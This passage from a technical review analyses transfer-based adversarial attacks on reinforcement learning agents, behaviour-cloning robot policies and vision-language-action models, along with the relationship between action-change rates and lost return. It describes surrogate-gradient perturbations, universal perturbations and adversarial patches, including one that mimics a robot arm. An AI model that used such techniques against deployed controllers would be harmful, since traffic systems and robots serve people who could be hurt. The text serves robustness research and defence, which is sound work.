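Huang and colleagues tested how transfer changes as the surrogate becomes less like the target. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random weights and kept up to three that performed within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. They then attacked each agent with FGSM under all three norms, taking the gradient from the target itself, from another agent trained with the same algorithm, or from an agent trained with a different algorithm.

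They tried every available pairing of agents. A game with a full set of nine agents gives 18 pairs that share an algorithm and 54 that do not. Some games had fewer agents. For example, only one A3C agent was good enough at Seaquest, so no other A3C agent could serve as its surrogate. Each result is an average over ten episodes.

Return loss was largest with white-box access, smaller with a surrogate trained with another random seed, and smaller still with one trained with another algorithm. In most games, the cross-algorithm attack still reduced return significantly, especially at larger budgets. The gradient account predicts this order if agents with less in common have less well-aligned gradients, but Huang and colleagues did not measure this alignment. All their agents had the same network architecture, so an attacker who has to guess the architecture might do worse than their cross-algorithm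 results suggest.

The L1 attacks were an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, attacks computed on a surrogate trained with another algorithm worked nearly as well as those computed on the target's own network. The false ball in Pong suggests a possible explanation. Any competent agent has to pay attention to the ball, so the deception may depend little on the fine detail of the gradients.

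The results include neither an action-change rate nor a comparison with random noise. A smaller return loss across algorithms could mean that fewer of the target's actions changed, or that just as many changed but the new actions were less harmful. The missing noise comparison matters because *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later found that small uniform noise alone can significantly impair an agent. In 28,224 dimensions, noise should do very little at the smallest budgets, so most of the damage there probably comes from the direction of the perturbation. At the largest budgets, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from direction.

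*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) reports the same order for attacks on a DQN that managed a simulated delivery vehicle's energy use. Perturbations from another DQN were more effective than those from an implicit quantile network (IQN), a related algorithm that estimates the distribution of returns instead of only the average. The IQN also had a different network structure, settings and training process, so it isn't clear which difference weakened the attack.

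### Directions shared between states and games

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every observation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) asks whether one direction can work throughout an episode, or even in another game. She calls a direction sensitive if a small step along it greatly reduces expected return, while a random step of the same length leaves it about the same. She rejects a definition based on whether the small step changes the agent's action when the random step does not, because the new action may be no worse.

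A linear example shows how one direction can work in many states. Suppose the agent gives each action $a$ the score $w_a^\top s$ and takes the action with the highest score. Adding $\epsilon w_b$ to the observation raises the score of action $b$ by $\epsilon\|w_b\|^2$ in every state. If the weight vectors are not too similar, so that $w_a^\top w_b < \alpha \|w_b\|^2$ for some $\alpha < 1$, every other score rises by less than $\epsilon\alpha\|w_b\|^2$. If $b$ was never more than $d$ behind the best action, the agent will choose $b$ everywhere once

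$$\epsilon > \frac{d}{(1-\alpha)\|w_b\|^2}.$$

This is disastrous if $b$ earns nothing in many of the states where the agent normally collects its reward.

Korkmaz tested the idea on Atari agents trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN. She measured damage by

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}},$$

where the three scores are the agent's score without an attack ($\max$), its score under the attack ($\text{set}$), and its score when it takes the worst available action in every state ($\min$). The numerator is the return loss, undiscounted. For a perfect Pong player whose worst score is −21, an impact of 0.5 would mean a final score of 0.

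She found the directions with two methods. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) method searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the agent's action. Elastic-net regularisation (ENR) adds an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels. She then gave every perturbation the same L2 norm, small enough that Gaussian noise of that norm had little effect. These are the average impacts over ten episodes:

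| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENR, new direction for every state | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| ENR, one direction from the same game | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| ENR, one direction from another game | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| C&W, one direction from the same game | 0.118 | 0.649 | 0.019 | 0.956 | 0.228 | 1.000 |
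| C&W, one direction from another game | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

A single ENR direction, taken from one random state and added to every frame of another episode, often did more damage than a new direction for every state. In JamesBond, the new directions produced a variety of different actions and barely reduced the agent's performance. The single direction kept pushing the agent towards action 12, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck in a position from which almost any other action would have freed it. Of all the actions that the perturbation changed, 71% became the same action in CrazyClimber, 38% in BankHeist and 35% in JamesBond. These percentages don't measure how often the perturbation changed an action.

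The evidence that games share adversarial directions depends heavily on the method used to find them. ENR directions from another game had a large effect in most of the six games, but C&W directions had no more effect than Gaussian noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. As in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, perturbations concentrated on fewer pixels transferred best. Perhaps strongly altering a few pixels disturbs most Atari networks, wherever those pixels are. Gaussian noise doesn't test for this because it spreads the same L2 norm over the whole screen. A stricter comparison would keep the ENR perturbation's pixel values but shuffle their positions.

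Korkmaz's explanation is that the games share "non-robust features", patterns that help an agent choose well but a tiny perturbation can alter. Sharing these features means more than looking alike, since in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the work, she reports no correlation between how similar two games look and how much damage a direction from one does in the other.

The shared directions also affected agents whose training was meant to prevent such attacks. Korkmaz computed directions on ordinary agents and applied them to agents trained with the robust method of Zhang and colleagues:

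| Target agent's game | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

For RoadRunner and Pong, the other game was CrazyClimber. Oddly, a perturbation direction from CrazyClimber did more damage in RoadRunner than one from RoadRunner itself. If anything, this suggests that training the surrogate on the same task matters less here than one might expect.

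### Attackers trained on many environments

An attacker who doesn't know the target's environment can prepare for several possibilities. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, did this for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Their attacker is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a perturbation changing each value by at most $\epsilon$. They trained it to minimise the total reward of a collection of surrogate agents, then tested it on target agents from held-out conditions. The collection covered 21 settings of the robot's dynamics, five reward functions, five action spaces, four training algorithms and four network structures.

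Training on varied surrogates made the attack consistently stronger when the target differed in its dynamics, network structure or action space. The attack sometimes beat FGSM and PGD even though they had white-box access to the target. This is possible because the attacking network learned to reduce reward over a whole episode, while FGSM and PGD raise a loss on one observation at a time.

Transfer was worst when the target had learned from a different reward function, although the attack still had some effect on Walker2d. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the larger differences between policies that pursue different goals. The result seems at odds with Korkmaz's finding that directions carry over between games with different rewards. One possible reason is the size of the observations. A stack of Atari frames has thousands of directions unrelated to the task, and agents for different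 games could share a weakness to some of them, whereas standard HalfCheetah and Walker2d observations each have 17 numbers, nearly all relevant to movement.

The small observation also makes random noise a stronger baseline. In 17 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.20 with the gradient, roughly 40 times the figure for Atari. Pan and colleagues compare their attack with other attacks but not with random perturbations, and they measure final reward but not changes in action.

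### When a poor copy is good enough

An attacker who can only watch the target has to train an imitation of it to use as a surrogate. Behzadan and Hsu's results suggested that a more accurate imitation makes a better surrogate. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, however, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) found that a much less accurate imitation worked almost as well as a more accurate one.

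The target is a PPO agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction based on one in Cologne. Radio reports give it the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes, 16 numbers in all. Every ten seconds it chooses one of eight signal phases. The attacker controls the reports from one of the four approach roads and can add imaginary vehicles to that road's two queues. The attacker also observes the traffic on that road and the phases the agent chooses, and uses this data to train an imitation of the agent.

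The imitation predicted the agent's choice with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.99 for one trained on all 16 numbers. The attacker then used PGD on the imitation to decide how many vehicles to report. Saleh and colleagues also tested two attackers with no surrogate, one that always reported the longest queue the budget allowed and one that added random numbers of vehicles. This is the average waiting time across the network, in seconds, for budgets of 10 and 20 imaginary vehicles per lane:

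| Attack | 10 vehicles | 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, own road only (accuracy 0.79) | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Imitation, full reports (accuracy 0.99) | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Longest possible queue, no surrogate | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Random inflation, no surrogate | 9.8 | 16.2 |

Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds. The averages for the two imitations were within about 1.5 seconds of each other, but a formal test did not establish that the imitations were equivalent. In a separate comparison at ten vehicles, an attacker using the agent's real gradients under the same restrictions caused a wait of 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the surrogate.

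Accuracy can still matter, but this attacker can change only two numbers and can only increase them. If the most harmful direction is to raise both equally, every permitted perturbation already has a cosine of at least 0.71 with it, so a surrogate can add very little. A rule that always reports the maximum does at least as well. Random inflation is weaker but still produces about 45% of the extra waiting caused by the poorer imitation at ten vehicles. When Saleh and colleagues removed the restrictions and gave the attacker white-box access, the average wait rose to 56 seconds, so gradients become valuable when the attacker has more directions to choose from.

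The surrogate did let the attacker leave about a quarter of the agent's decisions alone, and it could steer the agent towards phases that served the attacker's own road. The attack did damage because the agent gave that road too much green time. The road's share rose from 46% to 66% at ten vehicles, while waits on the other three roads grew from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the attack on five newly trained agents, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the agent in the table was one of the more vulnerable ones. Even with 20 imaginary vehicles per lane, that agent did better than a fixed timetable, under which vehicles waited 38.9 seconds.

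A similar restriction affects a study of CyberStrike, a strategy game in which an agent directs four hackers against a defended computer network. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, trained three A2C agents and two DQN agents on different versions of the game. Each agent observes 100 numbers, and the attacker changes one at a time, using FGSM on a surrogate to push the agent towards a chosen action. Bissey and colleagues count an attack as transferable if the target agent's action changes at all, and separately count how often the target takes the chosen action.

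The first measure, the action transfer rate, depended mostly on which agent was under attack. Each A2C agent had roughly the same rate whichever surrogate the attacker used and whichever action it aimed for. This is expected, because the attacker can change only one number, and the surrogate determines little more than whether to raise or lower it. The differences between targets could reflect how narrowly each agent separates its options. The measure is also lenient, because an action consists of four orders, one for each hacker, and a change in any of them counts as transfer.

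The results for the DQN agents were different under the stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent takes the action the attacker chose. Attacks that used the target's own network succeeded in 45.8% of attempts against one DQN agent and 2.3% against the other. Attacks transferred from a different agent never succeeded. For the A2C agents, direct and transferred attacks produced the chosen action at about the same low rate. An attacker therefore seems to need much more information about a DQN agent to force a particular action than to merely disturb it.

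Bissey and colleagues studied game outcomes separately, on a DQN agent attacked without a surrogate. They hid from the agent that one enemy computer was defending another, and continued the game only when this changed the agent's action. Attacks in the first two steps tended to help the agent, and fewer enemy computers survived. Attacks at steps 10 and 15 did the most harm. Bissey and colleagues didn't follow the transferred attacks to the end of the game, so their action transfer rates don't indicate how many games an agent would lose because of a transferred attack.

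An imitation's accuracy is an indirect guide to transfer. It measures how often the imitation and its target choose the same action on clean observations, but transfer depends on how they respond to small changes, which can differ even when their actions agree. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* examines these responses more directly by comparing which parts of the image influence each network's output. Of several surrogates, including some trained on related tasks, the imitation tended to be the most similar to the target on this measure.

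### Robot policies trained by imitation

Many robot controllers learn from human demonstrations without any reward, a method called behaviour cloning. Because there is no return to measure, researchers count completed tasks instead. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared five such algorithms on three simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square).

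They used a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every camera image, with an L-infinity budget of 0.0625. These are the success rates for Square:

| Source of the perturbation | Vanilla BC | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Random noise | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Vanilla BC | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
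| LSTM-GMM | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| VQ-BET | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| The target itself (white-box) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Vanilla BC predicts an action directly from the image, LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier images, Diffusion Policy refines a random action over many steps, and VQ-BET builds actions from a learned set of codes. When the source and target have the same name, they are separately trained copies. The table omits the fifth algorithm, implicit behaviour cloning, because it rarely completed Square even without an attack.

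Random noise had no effect on Diffusion Policy, while a perturbation from another copy of the same algorithm cut its success rate from 0.96 to 0.12. The comparison slightly favours the attack, because noise drawn uniformly from the permitted range is mostly well below the limit, but that can't explain a gap this large. Transfer was again asymmetric. Perturbations from Diffusion Policy made Vanilla BC fail almost every time, but those from Vanilla BC barely affected Diffusion Policy.

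Kalra and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of the same type as the target is generally the most effective, though there are exceptions. On the Can task, for example, LSTM-GMM succeeded 48% of the time under perturbations from its own type but only 11% of the time under those from Diffusion Policy. The order that Huang and colleagues found in Atari therefore does not always hold.

Kalra and colleagues report that transferred attacks cut success on Lift by up to 88%. The figure matches LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.11. But random noise alone reduced that rate to 0.41, a cut of 57%, so the full drop may not be due to transfer. Transferred attacks caused no comparable drop in the other algorithms on Lift. Diffusion Policy still succeeded at a rate of 0.97 under perturbations from a second copy of itself, although a white-box attack reduced its rate to 0.47.

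Attacks transferred better on Can and Square than on Lift. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks leave less room for error in the robot's movements. If so, a change in action that doesn't stop the robot from lifting a cube could still make it fail to fit a nut over a rod. They did not measure how far the actions moved, so they can't rule out that the perturbations changed the actions less on Lift. All five algorithms also process images with the same type of network, ResNet-18, and Kalra and colleagues leave open whether transfer comes from shared visual features, similar architectures, similar training losses or similar behaviour.

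### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers build them on large pretrained models that handle images and text. Attackers commonly use a patch, a small picture placed in the camera's view. The patch can greatly change the limited area it covers, so the small-step estimate predicts its effect poorly.

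Researchers study both changes in VLA models' actions and task failures. According to *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), the first systematic study of these models' robustness proposed three objectives for a patch: maximising the deviation in the predicted actions, disrupting the direction of the robot's hand movement, and forcing a particular trajectory. All three concern the robot's actions and require access to the target model. Task completion is a separate measurement.

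*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) uses different objectives to optimise a transferred attack and to measure its success. The attacker optimises the patch on one surrogate model to change that model's internal features, the numbers it computes from the image before it chooses an action. The paper then measures success on target models that the attacker has never seen. The attacker changes features because the surrogate's features have a strong linear relationship with the targets'. If a target's features are roughly a fixed matrix times the surrogate's, a patch that shifts one set will usually shift the other. Both networks then respond to changes in the image through the same intermediate quantities, so their gradients are more likely to align.

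*VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports an average task failure rate of 63.68% across 12 target models. Rates for earlier attacks were 42.66 to 45.41 percentage points lower, or roughly 18% to 21%. The attack relies on the observation that these models locate the robot's own arm in the image before they plan a movement. The patch imitates an arm and draws attention away from the real one. As with the false ball in Pong, this could transfer between very different networks because they all need the same information. The models may also fail some tasks without the patch, so the natural comparison would be their failure rate with an irrelevant picture of the same size.

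The attacker may not need a VLA model as a surrogate. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* proposes an attack that uses only the "ancestor", the vision-language model from which a developer built the target. The ancestor has never controlled a robot and has no robot actions for the attacker to change, so any transfer has to come from how the two models process images and text.

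## When a changed action costs reward

The surrogate and the target agent's network together determine whether a perturbation changes the target's action, but how much reward the target loses by taking the new action depends on the environment. The attack changes the state the agent observes from $s$ to $\nu(s)$, so the agent in effect follows the policy $\pi_\nu(a|s) = \pi(a|\nu(s))$ instead of $\pi$. As Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, the return then depends only on how the new policy performs in the environment, not on the network that produced it.

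Some attacks rely on the assumption that any changed action is harmful. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, search for perturbations that change the target's action probabilities as much as possible. They justify this with Bellman's principle of optimality, arguing that if the agent's action changes at any point, the rest of the episode must earn less than the optimal return. That would be true if the agent played perfectly and never had two equally good actions to choose from, but even then the lost reward could be tiny.

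### The exact link

The performance difference lemma gives the exact size of the shortfall. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to analyse a training method, but the lemma compares the returns of any two policies, so it also applies to an agent's policy with and without an attack.

Take one attacked episode that starts in state $s_0$, and let $V^\pi$ be the value function of the unattacked policy. Then

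$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left[ r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t) \right] = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t - V^\pi(s_0),$$

because every value except the first appears twice with opposite signs. On average, $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ equals $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$. Taking the expectation and reversing the signs gives the discounted return loss:

$$V^\pi(s_0) - V^{\pi_\nu}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left( V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) \right)\right].$$

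The difference $c(s,a) = V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the future return that the agent loses by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following its original policy afterwards. A deterministic policy has $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s, \pi(s))$, so this loss is zero whenever the attack leaves the action unchanged, and only changed actions contribute to the sum.

The sum is exact even for an attack that never stops. Each term is the reward lost by one changed action if the agent then returned to its original policy, and the sum counts every later change separately, in the state where it happens. For the same reason, the expectation is over the states that the agent visits under attack, not those it would have visited otherwise.

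The identity also holds without discounting if the episode has a fixed maximum length, provided that $V$ and $Q$ take account of how many steps remain. (The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* set this version as an exercise.) If $K$ is the number of changed actions in an attacked episode and $\bar{c}$ their average cost, weighted so that every changed action counts equally, then for a deterministic policy

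$$\Delta_{\text{return}} = \mathbb{E}[K] \times \bar{c}.$$

Return loss depends on how often the attack changes the agent's actions and how much each change reduces return. The states the attack leads the agent into affect both. The action transfer rate measures only how often actions change.

### A hundred-step example

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent earns a reward of 1 at each step, for an undiscounted return of 100. The agent's choice of action matters only at step 10, where a wrong action ends the episode right after the agent collects that step's reward. Attack A changes the agent's actions at 70 other steps, while attack B changes only the action at step 10.

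| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed actions | 70 | 1 |
| Action-change rate on observations from a clean episode | 70% | 1% |
| Action-change rate on the steps actually played | 70% | 10% |
| Cost of each changed action | 0 | 90 |
| Return under attack | 100 | 10 |
| Return loss | 0 | 90 |

At step 10, the agent can still collect 91 rewards, including the one for that step. After the wrong action, it collects only 1 of them, so it loses 90 and its return falls from 100 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, Attack B would reduce the discounted return of 63.4 by 53.8.

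Attack B's action-change rate depends on which observations are counted, because the attack shortens the episode. Perturbing each observation from a recorded clean episode changes one action in 100. Counting during the attacked episode gives one in 10, because the episode ends after 10 steps. Both rates are correct, but a paper should state which observations its rate covers. A reader could not tell from either rate that Attack B is the harmful attack.

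### What a deviation can cost

Changing an action reduces return least when the two actions are nearly equal in value, such as moving up or down in Pong while the ball is far away. These actions are also the easiest to change. A DQN's action scores are its estimates of $Q$, so the gap that a perturbation has to close is the network's estimate of how much the change will reduce return. If the estimates are accurate, a perturbation that can close gaps of up to 0.05 will only cause changes that each reduce return by 0.05 or less. A weak attack could therefore have a high action-change rate even though almost all of the changes have little effect on return. This argument does not directly apply to agents such as PPO, whose action scores are not estimates of return.

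Some errors reduce an agent's reward, but the agent can recover from them. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason that maximising the change in an agent's behaviour is not the same as minimising its reward. In their example, a simulated four-wheeled robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all the robot's observations, the robot strayed a little but still reached the goal. When they concentrated the same perturbation budget on its observations of what lay in front of it, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

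A simple model shows what recoverable errors add up to. Suppose that an agent has to walk 100 steps along a corridor and loses 1 point per step until it arrives. A single step in the wrong direction costs it 2 points, one for the wasted step and one for walking back. If an attack reverses each step with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$\Delta_{\text{return}} = \frac{200\,p}{1-2p}.$$

The expected loss is 25 points at $p = 0.1$, about 67 at $p = 0.2$ and 400 at $p = 0.4$. Every deviation still reduces the return by exactly 2 points, but a slower agent takes more steps, and each step gives the attacker another chance to change the action. At $p = 0.5$, the agent makes no progress on average and the expected loss is infinite. Return loss can therefore grow much faster than the action-change rate, even when every deviation lowers the return by the same amount.

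An irreversible error loses the agent all the reward it could still have earned, as at step 10 in the earlier example. A fall does the same to a walking robot if it ends the episode. Whether an error is reversible can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a Pong player would win every point if left alone, but an attack makes it miss from the first point on. Each of the first 20 misses lowers its final score by 1, so if the attack stopped there, the player would still win with +1 instead of +21. The twenty-first miss loses the game with a score of −21, a further drop of 22 that brings the total loss of return to 42.

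Drift is harder to spot because no single deviation looks dangerous. For example, suppose a car has one metre to spare on each side of its lane, and an attack moves it 30 centimetres to the right at each step. After any of the first three moves, the controller could steer back to the middle if the attack stopped, so these moves reduce the reward very little. The fourth takes the car off the road. An experimenter who measured the effect of deviations on reward only in clean episodes, with the car in the middle of the lane, would conclude that the attack was harmless.

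Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch": the average cost over the states that the original policy visits can differ greatly from the average over those that the new policy visits. One of their theorems limits the difference. They consider an agent that follows another policy with a fixed probability at each step, which also describes an attacker who strikes at random with probability $p$. Write $\bar{c}_{\text{clean}}$ for the average cost of the attacked agent's actions over the states of clean episodes, with later states discounted, and $c_{\max}$ for the largest expected cost (ignoring its sign) in any state. Rewritten for return loss, the theorem is

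$$V^\pi - V^{\text{attack}} \le \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\left[\bar{c}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{2\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}\,c_{\max}\right].$$

The first term is the prediction from clean episodes, and the second allows for drift. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $c_{\max}$ is 0.18 if the attacker strikes once in a thousand steps, about 1 for once in a hundred, and 1.8 for once in ten. Predictions from clean episodes are therefore reliable only when attacks are very rare or no state is much more dangerous than the average. Kakade and Langford mention that a two-state environment can reach the limit exactly, so the drift term is not just an artefact of the proof.

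A deviation can also increase the expected reward. This can't happen if the policy is optimal, because no action is worth more than the one it chooses. But trained agents are rarely optimal, and a perturbation sometimes pushes them into a better action, as the early attacks on the CyberStrike agent did. Sun and colleagues report another case in Walker2d, where an agent trained to resist perturbations averaged 4,487 points on clean observations and 4,867 when random noise was added to them. The standard deviations over 50 episodes were 61 and 39, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The actions caused by the noise must have been better on average than those the agent would have chosen without it.

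### A bound that runs one way

Return loss can't be calculated from the amount by which an attack changes a policy, but it can be bounded. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for their state-adversarial Markov decision process. If $\nu^*$ is the most harmful attacker for policy $\pi$, then

$$\max_s \left\{ V^\pi(s) - V^{\pi_{\nu^*}}(s) \right\} \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\; \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big),$$

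where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for a single step and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is again the total variation distance.

The theorem assumes a fixed policy, $\gamma < 1$, and perturbations within $B(s)$ chosen by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Under the same restrictions, an attacker who uses a surrogate can do no more harm than $\nu^*$, so the bound also covers transferred attacks.

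The performance difference identity leads to nearly the same result in a few lines. In any one state, the expected cost under attack is

$$\sum_a \left[\pi(a|s) - \pi(a|\nu(s))\right] Q^\pi(s,a) \le D_{\text{TV}} \times \left(\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)\right).$$

All Q-values lie between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference in brackets is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Summing the discounted losses over the episode contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the constant $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

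For $\gamma = 0.99$, this constant is 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, while Zhang and colleagues give 19,802 times $R_{\max}$. The difference seems to come from a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ missing from one term of their proof. Zhang, Duan and colleagues include this factor when they quote the underlying inequality, and restoring it to the proof gives exactly 20,000.

Both constants are far larger than the most an agent can lose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return always lies between −100 and +100 times $R_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation distance is below about 1% in every state. Even in the three-state example that Zhang and colleagues designed to show total failure, the value falls from 100 to 0, while the bound on the loss is 19,802.

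A DQN's policy is deterministic, so the distance is always 0 or 1. If any permitted perturbation changes the action in any state, even one the agent never visits, the bound is 99 times the largest possible loss. For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to a deterministic policy to make the distance meaningful. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a perturbation that moves the action by a small distance $d$ produces a total variation distance of about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. The bound is informative only if every permitted perturbation moves the action by less than about 2.5% of $\sigma$.

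It would also be a mistake to put an action transfer rate into this formula, because the rate is an average over observations and the theorem needs the maximum over all states. The inequality that Zhang, Duan and colleagues quote does allow an average. If $\rho$ is the action-change rate over the states of clean episodes, with later states discounted, then

$$\left|V^\pi(s_0) - V^{\pi_\nu}(s_0)\right| \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\rho .$$

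At $\gamma = 0.99$, a rate of 0.1% limits the loss to 20 times $R_{\max}$, a tenth of the maximum. At a rate of 1%, the limit equals the maximum. Attack B in the hundred-step example has a discounted rate of 0.91%, which gives a limit of 183, but the actual loss is 53.8.

These bounds guarantee a small loss when the change to the policy is small enough, but a large change need not cause a large loss, because the changed actions may be just as good as the original ones. Attack A, for example, changes 70 actions without losing any reward. The last formula uses an absolute value, so it also allows a change to the policy to produce a gain.

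The guarantee is still useful for defence. Zhang and colleagues use it to justify a training method that penalises changes in the agent's actions under perturbation, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) builds on the same maximum total variation distance. Zhang and colleagues also proved that some of their DQN agents would not change particular actions under any perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 1/255. In Pong, they proved this for every action during play, so no attack within the budget could reduce the agent's score of 21.

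In RoadRunner, only 47.5% of the agent's actions were proven to stay the same under attack, yet it scored 44,638 without an attack and 44,678 under a 50-step PGD attack. A low percentage of proven actions is therefore poor evidence that an attack will reduce return. The scores don't show that the agent could make thousands of wrong moves without losing reward, because the attack did not necessarily change the unproven actions.

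### When the rate predicts the loss

The action transfer rate predicts return loss well when the changed actions are a representative sample of all the agent's actions. If an attack in the hundred-step example changes every action with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected loss is $90p$. The average loss is therefore 27 points for a surrogate that achieves a 30% transfer rate and 54 points for one that achieves 60%. Each episode still ends with either 10 or 100 points, so an experimenter would need many episodes to see this relationship.

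The reward lost per deviation must also be comparable. This is most plausible when the target agent, task, budget and attack method stay the same and only the surrogate varies. The average loss per deviation can differ so much between two games, or between a robust agent and a fragile one, that action transfer rates are of little use for comparing return. The attacks must also not lead the agent into very different states. In the corridor, the total loss is not proportional to the action transfer rate even though every deviation loses the same amount of reward, but the attack with the higher rate still does more damage.

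The ranking of two attacks reverses if the one that changes fewer actions makes up for it with costlier changes. When both average costs are positive, Attack B does more harm than Attack A, despite changing fewer actions, exactly when

$$\frac{\bar{c}_B}{\bar{c}_A} > \frac{\mathbb{E}[K_A]}{\mathbb{E}[K_B]}.$$

An attack that changes 20 actions per episode reduces reward more than one that changes 60 if each of its changes does, on average, more than three times as much damage. This can happen by accident or because the attacker chooses when to strike, as Lin and colleagues did by waiting for the ball to approach the paddle.

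Sun and colleagues compared two white-box attacks that both ignore reward. MaxDiff looks for the perturbation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. MinBest is the attack of Huang and colleagues on the agent's preferred action. These are some of the average scores over 1,000 episodes:

| Agent and game | L-infinity budget | No attack | MaxDiff | MinBest |
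|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 15 | −10 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 36,074 | 17,012 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 304 | 86 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 31,856 | 9,198 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 46 | 356 |

MinBest did more damage in 12 of the 13 tested combinations of agent and game, with A2C in Seaquest the only exception. This may be because a policy can change a great deal while the agent's preferred action stays the same. For example, a perturbation that changes the probabilities of three actions from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 produces a very large divergence, but it makes the agent more certain of the action it already preferred.

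That explanation can't apply to robots with continuous actions, where the equivalent of MaxDiff moves the action as far as it can. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a PPO agent in Walker2d, whose average score fell only from 4,620 to 4,469. Another of their attacks learns how much each action is worth to the agent, then steers the agent towards the worst action within reach. With the same budget, it reduced the score to 914. The gap was much smaller in Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, where the first attack reduced the score from 5,271 to 1,140 and the second reduced it to 1,036. Large changes in action evidently harmed the Humanoid agent in almost any direction, while the Walker2d agent could tolerate most of them. These results show that the attack designed to change actions the most is often not the most harmful. They don't link measured action-change rates to return, because neither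 paper reports how much the actions changed under each attack.

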